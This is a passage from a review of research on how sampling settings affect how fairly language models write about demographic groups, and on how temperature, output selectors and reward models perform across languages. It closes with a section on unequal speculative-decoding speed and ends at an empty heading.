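Brodkey and colleagues found a similar contrast between their two experiments. In the coffee experiment, which was purely about taste, learning a single mix for everyone left the worst-off group further from its best option than serving the coffees at random. In the other experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style, and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. Two of the answers were factually wrong, and the personas rarely liked them best. NLHF reduced the worst-off group's distortion from 1.74 with random answers to 1.36, and a policy that could treat groups differently reduced it to 1.07. The ratings came from a language model, so they may understate or overstate how much real readers differ.

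## Sampling settings and text about demographic groups

A sampling setting applies to everything a model writes, but the model's probabilities differ by subject, so the same change in temperature can alter text about women more than text about men. Researchers have tested this by having models write about specific demographic groups under many settings and scoring the results. This section concerns the people the text describes, not the users who request it.

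Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* as the first comprehensive study of the question. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early models that had no preference training. They used short prompts, such as "The man worked as" and "The gay person was known for", about men and women; Black, white and Asian people; Christians, Muslims and atheists; and gay, lesbian and straight people. Other prompts came from Wikipedia sentences about men and women, with the names removed.

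The models wrote 100 continuations for each prompt and setting, and the researchers cut each continuation to one sentence. Top-p ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, top-k from 10 to 2,000 and temperature from 0.4 to 0.9. Two automatic tools scored the texts. VADER estimates emotional tone from a word list and some rules about context. The other, a classifier trained on human labels, estimates "regard", or whether a text presents the group in a good or bad light. Dhamala and colleagues reported the share of texts about each group that were scored as negative.

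### More variety, more negative text

Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text. The correlation was above 0.83 for the short prompts and above 0.90 for the Wikipedia prompts, for every sampling method and measure used. When only top-k changed, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for texts about Asian people and from 17.4% to 36.3% for texts about Christians.

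Counts of negative words showed the same trend. As top-p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words went from 0.34% to 1.67% in text about Christians, and from 2.26% to 2.63% in text about atheists.

Individual examples could contradict the overall pattern. At a top-p of 0.2, one continuation of "the woman worked as a" described her as a prostitute, while at 0.8 another described her as a social worker. The most probable continuation is sometimes a stereotype, and narrow sampling then produces it repeatedly.

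The better-treated group could also change with the setting. In GPT-2's text, it changed from Christians to Muslims at a top-p of about 0.65. In GPT-Neo's text, it switched between Black and white people at a top-k of about 250. Two researchers who tested different settings could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Dhamala and colleagues list several earlier fairness papers that didn't report their settings.

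### A smaller gap that helped nobody

Gaps between groups generally narrowed as the settings let in more variety. The figures below are percentages of texts with negative regard.

| Model and setting | Group | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature | Women | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-2, temperature | Men | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Christians | 14.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Atheists | 37.6 | 45.5 |

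Text about both women and men became more negative, even though the gap between them fell from 11.0 points to 4.8. The gap narrowed because text about women, the better-treated group on this measure, worsened more. A developer who tracked only the gap would therefore record an improvement. The change is a loss even by a max-min standard, since the figure for men, the worse-off group, rose by 6.3 points.

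The narrower gap does not mean that any group is portrayed better, though someone who objects to unequal treatment in itself might still see some value in it. Lowering the temperature again would reduce negative text about both women and men but widen the gap between them. A fairness report therefore needs to include the figure for each group as well as the difference.

### Quality ratings

Dhamala and colleagues also asked whether settings that people rate highly are fairer. Crowd workers in the United States rated 150 texts per setting on a six-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent". The researchers concluded that quality and negativity were not correlated.

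Their figures are less clear than that. Five of the twelve correlations were not statistically significant. The other seven ranged from −0.60 to −0.88, which means that settings with better-rated text tended to produce less negative text. A developer who tunes sampling for quality may therefore get less negative text too. But each correlation rests on only six to ten settings, so none is precise. More importantly, the correlations use negativity averaged across groups, so even a strong one wouldn't show whether a highly rated setting treats the groups alike.

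Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, looked for a setting that balanced text quality against toxicity and negative sentiment. They tested six models, including three versions of GPT-3, with prompts about Black and white people. Fifty crowd workers in the United States rated texts that two of the models generated from prompts about Black people, judging how fluent each text was and how well it fitted its prompt. Das and Balke then chose the setting with the highest ratio of average quality to average toxicity and negative sentiment.

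The best values were a top-p of 0.6 to 0.7, a temperature of 0.7 with top-p, and a temperature of 0.5 to 0.6 with top-k. These look like reasonable starting points for models of that generation, but the evidence is limited because the quality scores came from ten texts per setting. Using the ratio to compare settings also relies on a judgement that halving toxicity is worth as much as doubling quality.

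The ratio also does not compare groups. Das and Balke replaced the group's name with a neutral marker before showing texts to raters, so that the name would not influence their quality ratings. As a result, raters could not say whether a text demeaned the group it described. Neither study reports whether raters from different backgrounds preferred different settings.

### Opposite effects of temperature

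Das and Balke found that higher temperatures generally produced less toxic and less negative text, the reverse of what Dhamala and colleagues had found. For example, with prompts about respect towards Black people, toxicity fell as temperature rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and fixed setting. Das and Balke treated the significant increases in the other two as artefacts of random generation.

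They attribute the fall to a higher temperature moving probability from the offensive words a model is most likely to produce to neutral ones. Dhamala and colleagues say that wider sampling lets in negative words. Both effects are possible, depending on which words the model was most likely to produce.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model writes something negative about atheists 60% of the time and about Christians 30% of the time. If each kind of continuation were a single token, these figures would be 69% and 16% at temperature 0.5. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would then reduce negative text about atheists and increase it about Christians.

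This account fits Das and Balke's finding that beam search, which looks for the most probable whole text, made GPT-2 more toxic at large search widths than any sampling setting did. The most probable continuations of those prompts were therefore probably toxic. But the account doesn't explain why toxicity also fell as temperature rose in text about white people, which was less toxic to begin with. The studies also differed in text length, prompts and the cut-off for calling a text negative. Together, they don't support a general rule that a higher or lower temperature is fairer.

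### What the classifiers measure

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring tools. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) scored the same GPT-2 texts with two sentiment tools. VADER rated text about women slightly more favourably than text about men (a ratio of 1.03), while a classifier based on the language model DistilBERT rated it slightly less favourably (0.94). Toxicity tools differed much more. On one set of GPT-3 texts, the ratio between the genders was 1.83 with one tool and 0.85 with another. For short GPT-2 continuations, changing the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 could also reverse which gender's text scored as more toxic.

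These tools also score the whole text, regardless of whom its negative words refer to. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a sentence in which a bride is the victim of a rape received a toxicity score of 0.98. Counting that sentence as hostile towards women confuses describing violence with expressing contempt. The regard classifier was an attempt to avoid this by measuring how a text portrays the group rather than its general tone.

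Dhamala and colleagues checked their tools against human labels on 164 low-quality texts. The correlation was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment, which is good enough to compare large averages but less reliable for small gaps. They also shuffled words in good sentences to see whether poor writing would mislead the classifiers. With half the words swapped, the share with negative regard fell only from 23.9% to 21.7%. Lighter shuffling gave similar results, which they found reassuring. But shuffling often obscures who did what to whom, so the small change also suggests that the classifier relies heavily on individual words. Sampling settings change a model's vocabulary, which could therefore shift the scores even when the model portrays a group the same way.

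### How uniformly a model portrays people

Text that is entirely kind can also serve a group poorly if it tells much the same story about every member. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tested for this in GPT-4o mini, a preference-trained model that accepts images. Lee gave it computer-generated faces of Black and white men and women and asked for a 50-word story about each person, collecting 3,000 stories per setting. Lee then converted each story into a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the stories about each group were.

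The table shows, in standard deviations of similarity, how much more alike the stories about Black people were than those about white people, and how much more alike the stories about women were than those about men.

| Temperature | Black compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

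Lee repeated the test with five values of top-p, and in 19 of the 20 comparisons the stories about Black people or women were more alike. The exception was the comparison by race at temperature 2, the highest the system allows. Raising the temperature to 1.5 almost removed the racial difference but increased the gender difference, so no temperature in the table minimizes both.

The smaller changes should be treated with caution, because the racial difference varied between two experiments that appear to have used the same default configuration. It was 0.25 at temperature 1 in one experiment and 0.16 at top-p 1 in the other, a gap about as large as the whole change between temperatures 0 and 1. The gender difference was 0.43 in both. For this model and task, there is therefore good evidence that the gender difference persists across settings, but not for exactly how the racial difference changes.

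### Tests on newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that sampling settings have less influence on preference-trained models than they had on GPT-2. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women at work. They counted the texts that contained any word from a list of stereotypes, such as "submissive", "aggressive" or "quiet".

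| Person described | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian man | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Muslim man | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Christian woman | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Muslim woman | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The difference between the highest and lowest figures fell from 6.2 points to 4.0, mainly because the figure for Muslim women rose. This resembles the pattern in GPT-2 but is much smaller, and since each figure is based on 400 texts, the changes could be due to chance. The kind of text had a much larger effect. The word list flagged 23% of stories about Muslim men but 4% of personnel memos about them. Some of that gap may come from the list itself, which would flag a story for describing a morning as "quiet". Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring misses implied stereotypes.

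Other tests also found small or inconsistent effects:

- In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests decisions by video game characters, raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 improved a fairness score by about 5% at most.
- *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature added noise to the scores, with no clear pattern across models.
- *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested whether programs written by four models treat people differently by characteristics such as age. No single temperature minimised bias for all of them.
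- *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's bias rate fell from 0.51 to 0.43 as temperature rose from 0 to 1, but its code quality also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, stayed largely stable.

*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Pandey and Chhetri, 2026) asked seven models in English about stereotypes common in Nepal. As temperature increased from 0 to 1, the share of cases in which a model agreed more with the stereotype than with its opposite rose from 0.36 to 0.43. When the models completed sentences that began like a stereotype, the rate of stereotyped endings stayed between 0.74 and 0.755.

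That stability is hard to interpret. Under the study's stated rule, an ending counted as stereotyped only if its similarity to the original sentence was above 0.7. The average similarity was about 0.22, which is too low for three-quarters of the endings to have passed, so the agreement figures are the more usable part of the study.

Preference training may be one reason for the weaker effects. If it concentrates a model's probability on a few kinds of answer, a moderate change in temperature will add few others. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models and by people, and found that changing the temperature did little to make the models' stories more varied. The least repetitive model was a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its preference training. The study did not examine demographic groups, so it supports this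 explanation only indirectly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did examine them, and found that when Phi-3 answered survey questions as a member of a given demographic group, its answers varied too little even at high temperatures.

### Who appears in the text

Sampling can also change which people a model writes about. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined the first names a model used to sign its answers. Black-coded names had 52% of the probability, but the model signed 79% of its answers with a Black-coded name at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9.

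Sampling settings can produce a skew like this when one group's probability is concentrated on fewer names. Suppose that two groups each have a total probability of 50%, but one group has a single name and the other has ten names at 5% each. A temperature of 0.7 raises the single name's probability to 73%. Top-p at 0.9 then removes three of the ten other names, which raises the single name's probability to 79%. Whether this accounts for the measured figure depends on how the model's probability was spread over the names.

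Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, recorded the gender of protagonists in stories about 60 occupations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.6% were women at temperature 1 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. The overall share hardly changed, but greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt never changes the protagonist's gender.

They found much larger effects in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The sampler for these models also determines which blanks to fill first. In stories about a manager, the model LLaDA gave a female protagonist a probability of 66%, but its default sampler produced one only 21% of the time.

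Che and colleagues identify two causes. The default sampler proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability, so it often discards a less likely pronoun. It also tends to fill in details that suggest a man before it chooses the first pronoun, which can turn a female majority into a male one. Raising the temperature barely helped, because the sampler still discarded the less likely words.

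Their remedy is to draw the first pronoun before anything else, either from the model's own probabilities or from a target that the developer sets. When the target was equal numbers of women and men, the results came within 1.4 points of it, and the text became more fluent. The model's own probabilities closely follow the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, so sampling faithfully from them reproduces the occupational stereotype.

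## Temperature and output selection across languages

People who write to a language model in Japanese need it to produce good Japanese, and if the system chooses among several answers, its selection method must also be able to pick out good Japanese. Khairi and colleagues tested how well temperature settings and selection methods developed mainly for English carry over to other languages. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya Expanse and Qwen3, and the 111-billion-parameter Command A in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Chinese.

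The models did three kinds of task, usually with five samples per question. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compared the selected answer with the greedy one. For school mathematics, a program checked the final number. For translation out of English, an automatic metric compared the output with a human reference. The greedy answer is a strong baseline because it matched or beat the average sample at every temperature in every language and task.

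### Hope and risk

Khairi and colleagues describe a pool of samples with two numbers:

hope = (score of the best sample − score of the greedy answer) / score of the greedy answer

risk = (score of the worst sample − score of the greedy answer) / score of the greedy answer

If the greedy answer scores 50 and five samples range from 35 to 60, the hope is 20%, which is the relative gain from picking the best sample, and the risk is −30%, which is the relative loss from picking the worst. The figures below are for Aya at temperature 0.7.

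| Task | Hope, English | Hope, other languages | Risk, English | Risk, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 38.8% | 55.5% | −51.5% | −65.3% |
| Mathematics | 11.9% | 18.7% | −23.8% | −23.7% |
| Average | 25.4% | 37.2% | −37.7% | −44.5% |

On average, a selector can improve or worsen results more in other languages than in English. But the extra risk comes entirely from open-ended requests, since the risk in mathematics is the same for English and the other languages. Khairi and colleagues scored the open-ended answers with an in-house reward model. Percentage changes in reward scores are hard to interpret because their zero point is arbitrary, and moving it would change both hope and risk.

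The difference in hope for mathematics is more reliable. A lower greedy score inflates the percentage, and Aya's greedy accuracy on the final test problems was 77.8% in English and 69.6% in the other languages. But at those accuracies, hope would still amount to about 9 percentage points in English and 13 in the other languages.

### Why some languages tolerate less heat

As temperature rises, the gap between the best and worst samples widens in every language. In English, average quality stays fairly steady, and the best of five samples keeps improving until the temperature is close to 1. In Japanese and Russian, average quality starts to fall at lower temperatures than in English, and the best sample starts to get worse much sooner. The worst sample also gets sharply worse on open-ended requests and translation.

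Khairi and colleagues did not test the cause. A likely one is that models have learned from less text in these languages and so give more probability to wrong continuations. Low temperatures hide this weakness and higher ones expose it. Suppose an answer has 20 points at which one wrong word would spoil it. At temperature 1, the model gives the wrong word a probability of 1% at each point in English and 5% in Japanese. The chance of a spoiled answer is then:

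| Temperature | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 18% | 64% |

In this example, Japanese at a temperature of 0.7 is already worse than English at 1. Length can add to the problem. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) points out that tokenizers split the same content into many more tokens in some languages than in others, which gives sampling more chances to go wrong.

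*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Llama-2-7B, an old model, translated English into Chinese. At temperature 1.5, the translations averaged 46 times as many characters as the source, compared with 0.76 times at temperature 0.5. One output at the higher temperature repeated the English source sentence and then broke down into fragments, which shows that a multilingual model can fail to write in the user's language at all.

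Other studies give mixed evidence on how much temperature sensitivity differs between languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared models' answers at temperatures 0.6 and 1. Numerical ratings changed by an average of 0.53 in English, 0.73 in Russian, 0.81 in Romanian and 0.87 in Hungarian, but yes-or-no answers were nearly as stable in Russian and Romanian as in English. These figures measure consistency, not quality. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found temperature 0 and the default settings equivalent for four of five models on each task. That result pools the languages, and with about 100 items per language, the test could not establish equivalence for each language separately.

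One low temperature sometimes suits users of different languages. In *CrisiLangs* (2026), human annotators compared crisis warnings that a model generated at three temperatures in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. In all five languages, they most often preferred the warnings generated at the lowest temperature, 0.2. They judged grammar and compliance with the task, so the result applies best to short messages in which variety has little value.

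Khairi and colleagues recommend a moderate temperature of 0.7 to 0.9 for pools of several samples. Precise tuning within that range seems to matter little, because the "hope" they measured was 48% at 0.7, 47% at 0.8 and 45% at 0.9.

### Which selectors work outside English

The next step is to pick one of the five samples. Khairi and colleagues compared four ways to do this on 250 open-ended prompts per language. The table gives the gain in win rate over the greedy answer, in percentage points, averaged over the two smaller models.

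| Selector | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability under the model | −7.4 | −4.6 |
| MBR with word overlap | +5.6 | −0.3 |
| Best-of-5 with a reward model | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| MBR with an LLM judge | +7.2 | +8.1 |

MBR with word overlap chooses the candidate that shares the most two-token sequences with the others. Khairi and colleagues suspect that it fails outside English because the pools contain more poor samples. If all good answers resemble one another, and so do all bad ones, choosing by agreement helps only when good answers outnumber bad ones. When 70% of samples are good, a majority of five will be good 84% of the time, so selection improves on a single sample. When half are good, the figure is 50% and selection makes no difference. When 40% are good, it falls to 32%, which is worse than taking a single sample.

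The evidence for this disparity is weaker than it looks from the averages. Almost all of the English gain came from Aya, which improved by 10.4 points, while Qwen improved by 0.8. With 250 prompts, each of these figures can also have a standard error of about six points. Aya showed a similar disparity on mathematics, where word overlap improved its results by 16.7 points in English and 2.4 in other languages. However, the English greedy answers may have been unusually poor, because every other selector also improved Aya more in English on those problems. Word overlap barely improved Qwen's results on mathematics in any language.

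The reward model and the LLM judge did at least as well outside English as in it, so the disparity depends on the selector. Both were large, strong models. The reward model had 70 billion parameters and ranked first on an English benchmark when Khairi and colleagues chose it. Its base model officially supports French, German and Spanish but not Japanese, Russian or Chinese. Even so, Aya gained 16.4 points in Japanese and 11.6 in Russian from best-of-5 selection with this reward model.

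The way GPT-4o rates answers may account for some of these gains. GPT-4o rated the strength of the preferences in the reward model's training data and also judged the final answers. Khairi and colleagues chose Command A as the LLM judge partly because its benchmark scores were close to GPT-4o's. The gains therefore show that the selectors can find answers that GPT-4o rates highly in several languages, but speakers of those languages may prefer different answers.

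### Adding the greedy answer to the pool

Khairi and colleagues' first remedy, hedged sampling, works as follows:

1. The model generates four answers at temperature 0.7.
2. It generates a fifth by greedy decoding.
3. The selector chooses among all five.

The selector can pick the greedy answer if the four random samples are poor. With the LLM judge and MBR, it picked the greedy answer for 35% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

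Compared with drawing all five samples at a temperature of 0.7, hedging raised the gain in win rate by 2.4 points in English and 2.2 in the other languages. Drawing each sample at a random temperature between 0 and 1 raised it by 8.8 points in English but only 1.5 in the other languages. Khairi and colleagues prefer hedging because it best balances the gains across languages.

Hedging balances quality across languages mostly by lowering it in English. Compared with random temperatures, hedging scores 6.4 points lower in English and 0.7 points higher in other languages. A developer who cared only about average quality for a mainly English-speaking public might reasonably choose random temperatures. A system that can identify the user's language can avoid this trade-off by using a different sampling method for each language.

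Adding min-p to hedging brought further gains for most of the tasks and selectors that Khairi and colleagues tried, most consistently in translation.

### Selecting with a checklist

Best-of-5 with a reward model takes five scoring passes, and MBR with a judge compares every pair of answers. Khairi and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Checklisted One-Pass Selection (CHOPS), which takes one call to an LLM judge:

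1. The judge receives the question and all five answers.
2. It writes a short list of yes-or-no questions that a good answer to this particular request should satisfy.
3. It compares the answers against the list and returns the number of the best one.

The instructions, which are always in English, ask for factual accuracy and, where relevant, attention to the language and its culture.

When the judge picked the best answer in one pass, without the checklist, the gain was 9.0 points in English and 5.3 in other languages. The checklist lowered the gain in English by 2.2 points, to 6.8, and raised it in the other languages by 1.8, to 7.1. Khairi and colleagues suggest that explicit criteria make the judge less sensitive to the uneven quality of the pool. The checklist had a negligible effect on mathematics, where the criterion is already clear.

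### Evidence from another language

The third remedy, cross-lingual MBR, uses answers in a second language to help choose among answers in the first. For a question in Japanese, it works like this:

1. The model generates five candidate answers in Japanese.
2. It receives the same question with an instruction to answer in English, and generates three more answers.
3. An LLM judge compares each Japanese candidate with all eight answers.
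4. The system shows the Japanese candidate that does best overall. It never shows the English answers.

This takes 40 comparisons, while ordinary MBR with five samples takes 25. To check that the benefit didn't come just from the extra samples, Khairi and colleagues also tried adding three answers in the user's own language, in Chinese, or in randomly chosen languages. The table shows gains over the greedy answer, averaged over the two models.

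| Language of the three extra answers | English candidates | Candidates in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the candidates | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| English | – | 12.9 |
| Chinese | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| Random | 8.8 | 9.5 |

English evidence helped the other languages most, by about three points more than extra answers in the same language. Chinese evidence helped English candidates by seven points, although that figure comes from one language and mostly from Qwen. The method seems to need a language in which the model is strong, but not necessarily English. In later tests, Khairi and colleagues used Chinese evidence for English questions and English evidence for everything else.

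Using English answers to help select a response in another language could also import English norms. Suppose a user asks in Japanese what to give at a wedding, where the Japanese custom is cash in a decorated envelope. Three of the Japanese candidates recommend cash and two recommend choosing from a gift list, while all three English answers recommend a gift list. A selector that counted agreement would choose cash by three to two from the Japanese candidates alone, but adding the English answers would make it choose the gift list by five to three.

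The actual method carries less risk than this because the judge compares the quality of two answers rather than rewarding similarity to the English one. A candidate that follows local custom could still lose if the judge treated the English advice as the standard, and three of every eight comparisons involve English answers. Khairi and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal such an effect because they translated their prompts from English and used GPT-4o to measure success. Testing for it would require questions on which customs differ, with local people judging the answers.

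The random mix of languages in the table did no better than extra answers in the user's own language, even though evidence from many languages might reduce the influence of any one culture. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a mix can instead make outputs more diverse. When the model's language of thought varied between samples, its outputs at temperature 1 were about as diverse as those from English alone at temperature 2. The paper applies this method to cultural pluralism. English evidence may be better for factual questions, while a mix seems more suitable for questions about custom.

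### Results on held-out tests

For the final tests, Khairi and colleagues used new prompts and combined hedging, min-p and each of three selectors. These are the gains over the greedy answer on open-ended requests:

| Selector | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 with a reward model | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Checklist in one pass | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| MBR with evidence from another language | 12.8 | 12.5 |

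With these methods, English speakers and speakers of other languages as a group gained about equally, but gains varied widely among the other languages. Without min-p, for instance, the checklist method improved Aya's results by 24 points in Spanish and 2 in Russian.

Output selection can help speakers of different languages equally and still leave some with worse answers. In mathematics, where answers are scored for correctness rather than by a judge's preference, best-of-5 raised Aya's accuracy from 77.8% to 85.6% in English and from 69.6% to 79.1% in the other languages. Qwen's accuracy rose from 95.0% to 98.0% in English and from 84.4% to 88.1% in the other languages. The gaps narrowed slightly, but English speakers still got more correct answers.

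The large model, Command A, also improved when it both wrote the samples and chose among them. The checklist gained 9.0 points on average and cross-lingual MBR gained 8.3, compared with 4.5 for the separate reward model. This is evidence that the gains do not require a selector larger than the model that wrote the samples. Drawing more samples was less reliable, since gains often levelled off after about ten samples and fell below zero in some languages.

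### Reward model accuracy in 23 languages

Output selection can work equally well across languages only if the scoring model does. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested scoring models without using them to select outputs. They machine-translated an English test set into 23 languages, filtered out poor translations, and measured how often reward models and LLM judges gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred in the English original.

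LLM judges lost an average of 3 points compared with English. Reward models that output a score directly, and those that derive one from a DPO-trained language model, lost more than 8. Some models also varied a great deal between languages:

| Model | Type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Direct scorer | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
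| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Direct scorer | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO-trained model | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

Given one good and one bad answer like those in the test, URM would choose the good one about 80% of the time in Spanish and 64% in Hebrew. Accuracy dropped most from English in ordinary conversation, by 20.8 points for URM but only 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. Average accuracy across all the models was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%).

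Some of the loss comes from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with a better one, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points. The labels marking the correct answers also come from English. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first agreed with 80% to 87% of them. Most disagreements concerned safety questions, where the speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. After the researchers filtered the items and revised labels in discussion with the speakers, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model applies the same preferences in every language. Gureja and colleagues say that it does not test cultural preferences.

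Newer models do much better. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports an average of 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an LLM judge, and 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on preference data entirely in English. GPT-4 Turbo had averaged 83.5%. *CROCO* also lists scores for six western European languages, which can be used with the overall averages to calculate the averages for the other 17. The reward model averages 90.7% on the six and 87.3% on the other 17, while the judge averages 91.3% and 90.6%. The judge is now nearly even across the benchmark's languages, but the reward model still has a moderate gap.

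### Scores that mean different things in different languages

A reward model or judge can be accurate on pairs and still score the same content differently across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models and LLM judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web received higher scores for identical content. The judges' average scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest scores.

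This shift has little effect on best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores and normally compares candidates in the same language. It matters when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show. With the same threshold for every language, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, even though accuracy on pairs was generally high.

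Zhou and colleagues give the example of the question of why free speech leads to hate speech. One reward model ranked the answer that challenged this premise higher in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so that answer failed the threshold in English and passed it in Ukrainian. Such a threshold gives weaker protection to people who write in Ukrainian.

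### Repeated sampling with small reward models

Khairi and colleagues used very large selectors, while Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, tested whether small ones also help. They drew between 5 and 100 answers from six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. One of their two reward models was URM, which had performed unevenly on M-RewardBench, and the other had only 2 billion parameters. Both had learned preferences only from English data.

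With the 2-billion-parameter reward model and 100 samples, every model's net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by more than 20 points, and two Llama models gained more than 35. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 samples. URM also helped most models, but hardly improved the largest one on open-ended prompts. Gupta and Srikumar also tried choosing the answer to which a separate language model assigned the highest probability. This worked on open-ended conversation but could reduce quality on programming and mathematics prompts, where fluent text can easily be wrong.

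These gains are measured against a single random sample, which is easier to beat than a greedy answer, so they are not directly comparable with Khairi and colleagues'. More importantly, the main figures are averages over languages, including English, so they do not show which languages' speakers gained most. Gupta and Srikumar report that the best selector varied. For Qwen models, for example, choosing by probability worked better with a Gemma scorer in Hindi but with a Llama scorer in Arabic. They conclude that perhaps no single selector is best for every language.

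In preliminary tests, they found no loss of quality from temperature, which seems to conflict with Khairi and colleagues' curves. One possible reason is that the preliminary tests combined a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, which removes many of the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature would let in.

### Languages and judges

Khairi and colleagues studied seven languages, all well represented in training data, and expect both the samples and the selection to be considerably worse in languages that a model does not officially support. M-RewardBench covers more languages, but *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of them counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh for that reason. Gupta and Srikumar included Punjabi and Telugu but reported their results only as part of averages. None of these studies separates dialects of the same language.

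Language models seem to give worse answers in less-resourced languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, and an LLM judge rated those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the difference seems to lie in the answers themselves. Because the temperature was always 1, the study cannot show whether a lower one would have helped the lower-scoring languages more than English.

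The choice of prompts also limits the findings. Translated English questions about code or mathematics make languages easy to compare, but speakers of Japanese or Russian may mostly ask about other things. Gupta and Srikumar's open-ended prompts were more culturally grounded, so their results are a useful complement.

When an LLM judges the outputs, the choice of judge can also change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model to label a 3-billion-parameter model's own answers, then trained the model on those labels. With one LLM judge, the trained model beat the original in all seven languages, with win rates of 61.0% in Danish and 55.5% in English. With a second judge, the win rates for the same comparisons were 49.3% and 47.4%. The first judge was far more accurate on M-RewardBench and is probably more reliable, but researchers using only the second would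 have concluded that training did nothing for Danish and slightly harmed English.

Human raters have confirmed some gains in translation. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) had a model revise its own translation up to 30 times and used a quality estimation metric to select the best version. Averaged over five target languages, annotators found the selected translations more accurate, more fluent and better in style than the first attempts. They judged the English-to-Chinese output to be high quality and the English-to-Dutch output to be lower quality, so speakers of different languages still received translations of different quality.

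### Unequal speed

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation more in some languages than in others, and raters' preferences don't cause this disparity. A small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system accepts it with probability min(1, p/q), and otherwise draws a replacement so that the overall output probabilities exactly match the large model's. Text quality stays the same, but generation is faster when the two models agree. Sandler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 accepted 62.5% of drafted tokens in English and 54.5% in Japanese. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each acceptance is independent, Japanese would get about 13% fewer tokens per check. On a larger set of mathematics problems with newer models, they report disparities of up to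 65% between English and Japanese, and a speed-up 60% lower in Telugu than in English. They attribute the problem to small models that fit some languages poorly. Retraining the small model with most weight on the languages it fitted worst reduced their measure of unfairness by 12% on average, without changing the large model's output probabilities.

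## Reward models and African American Language

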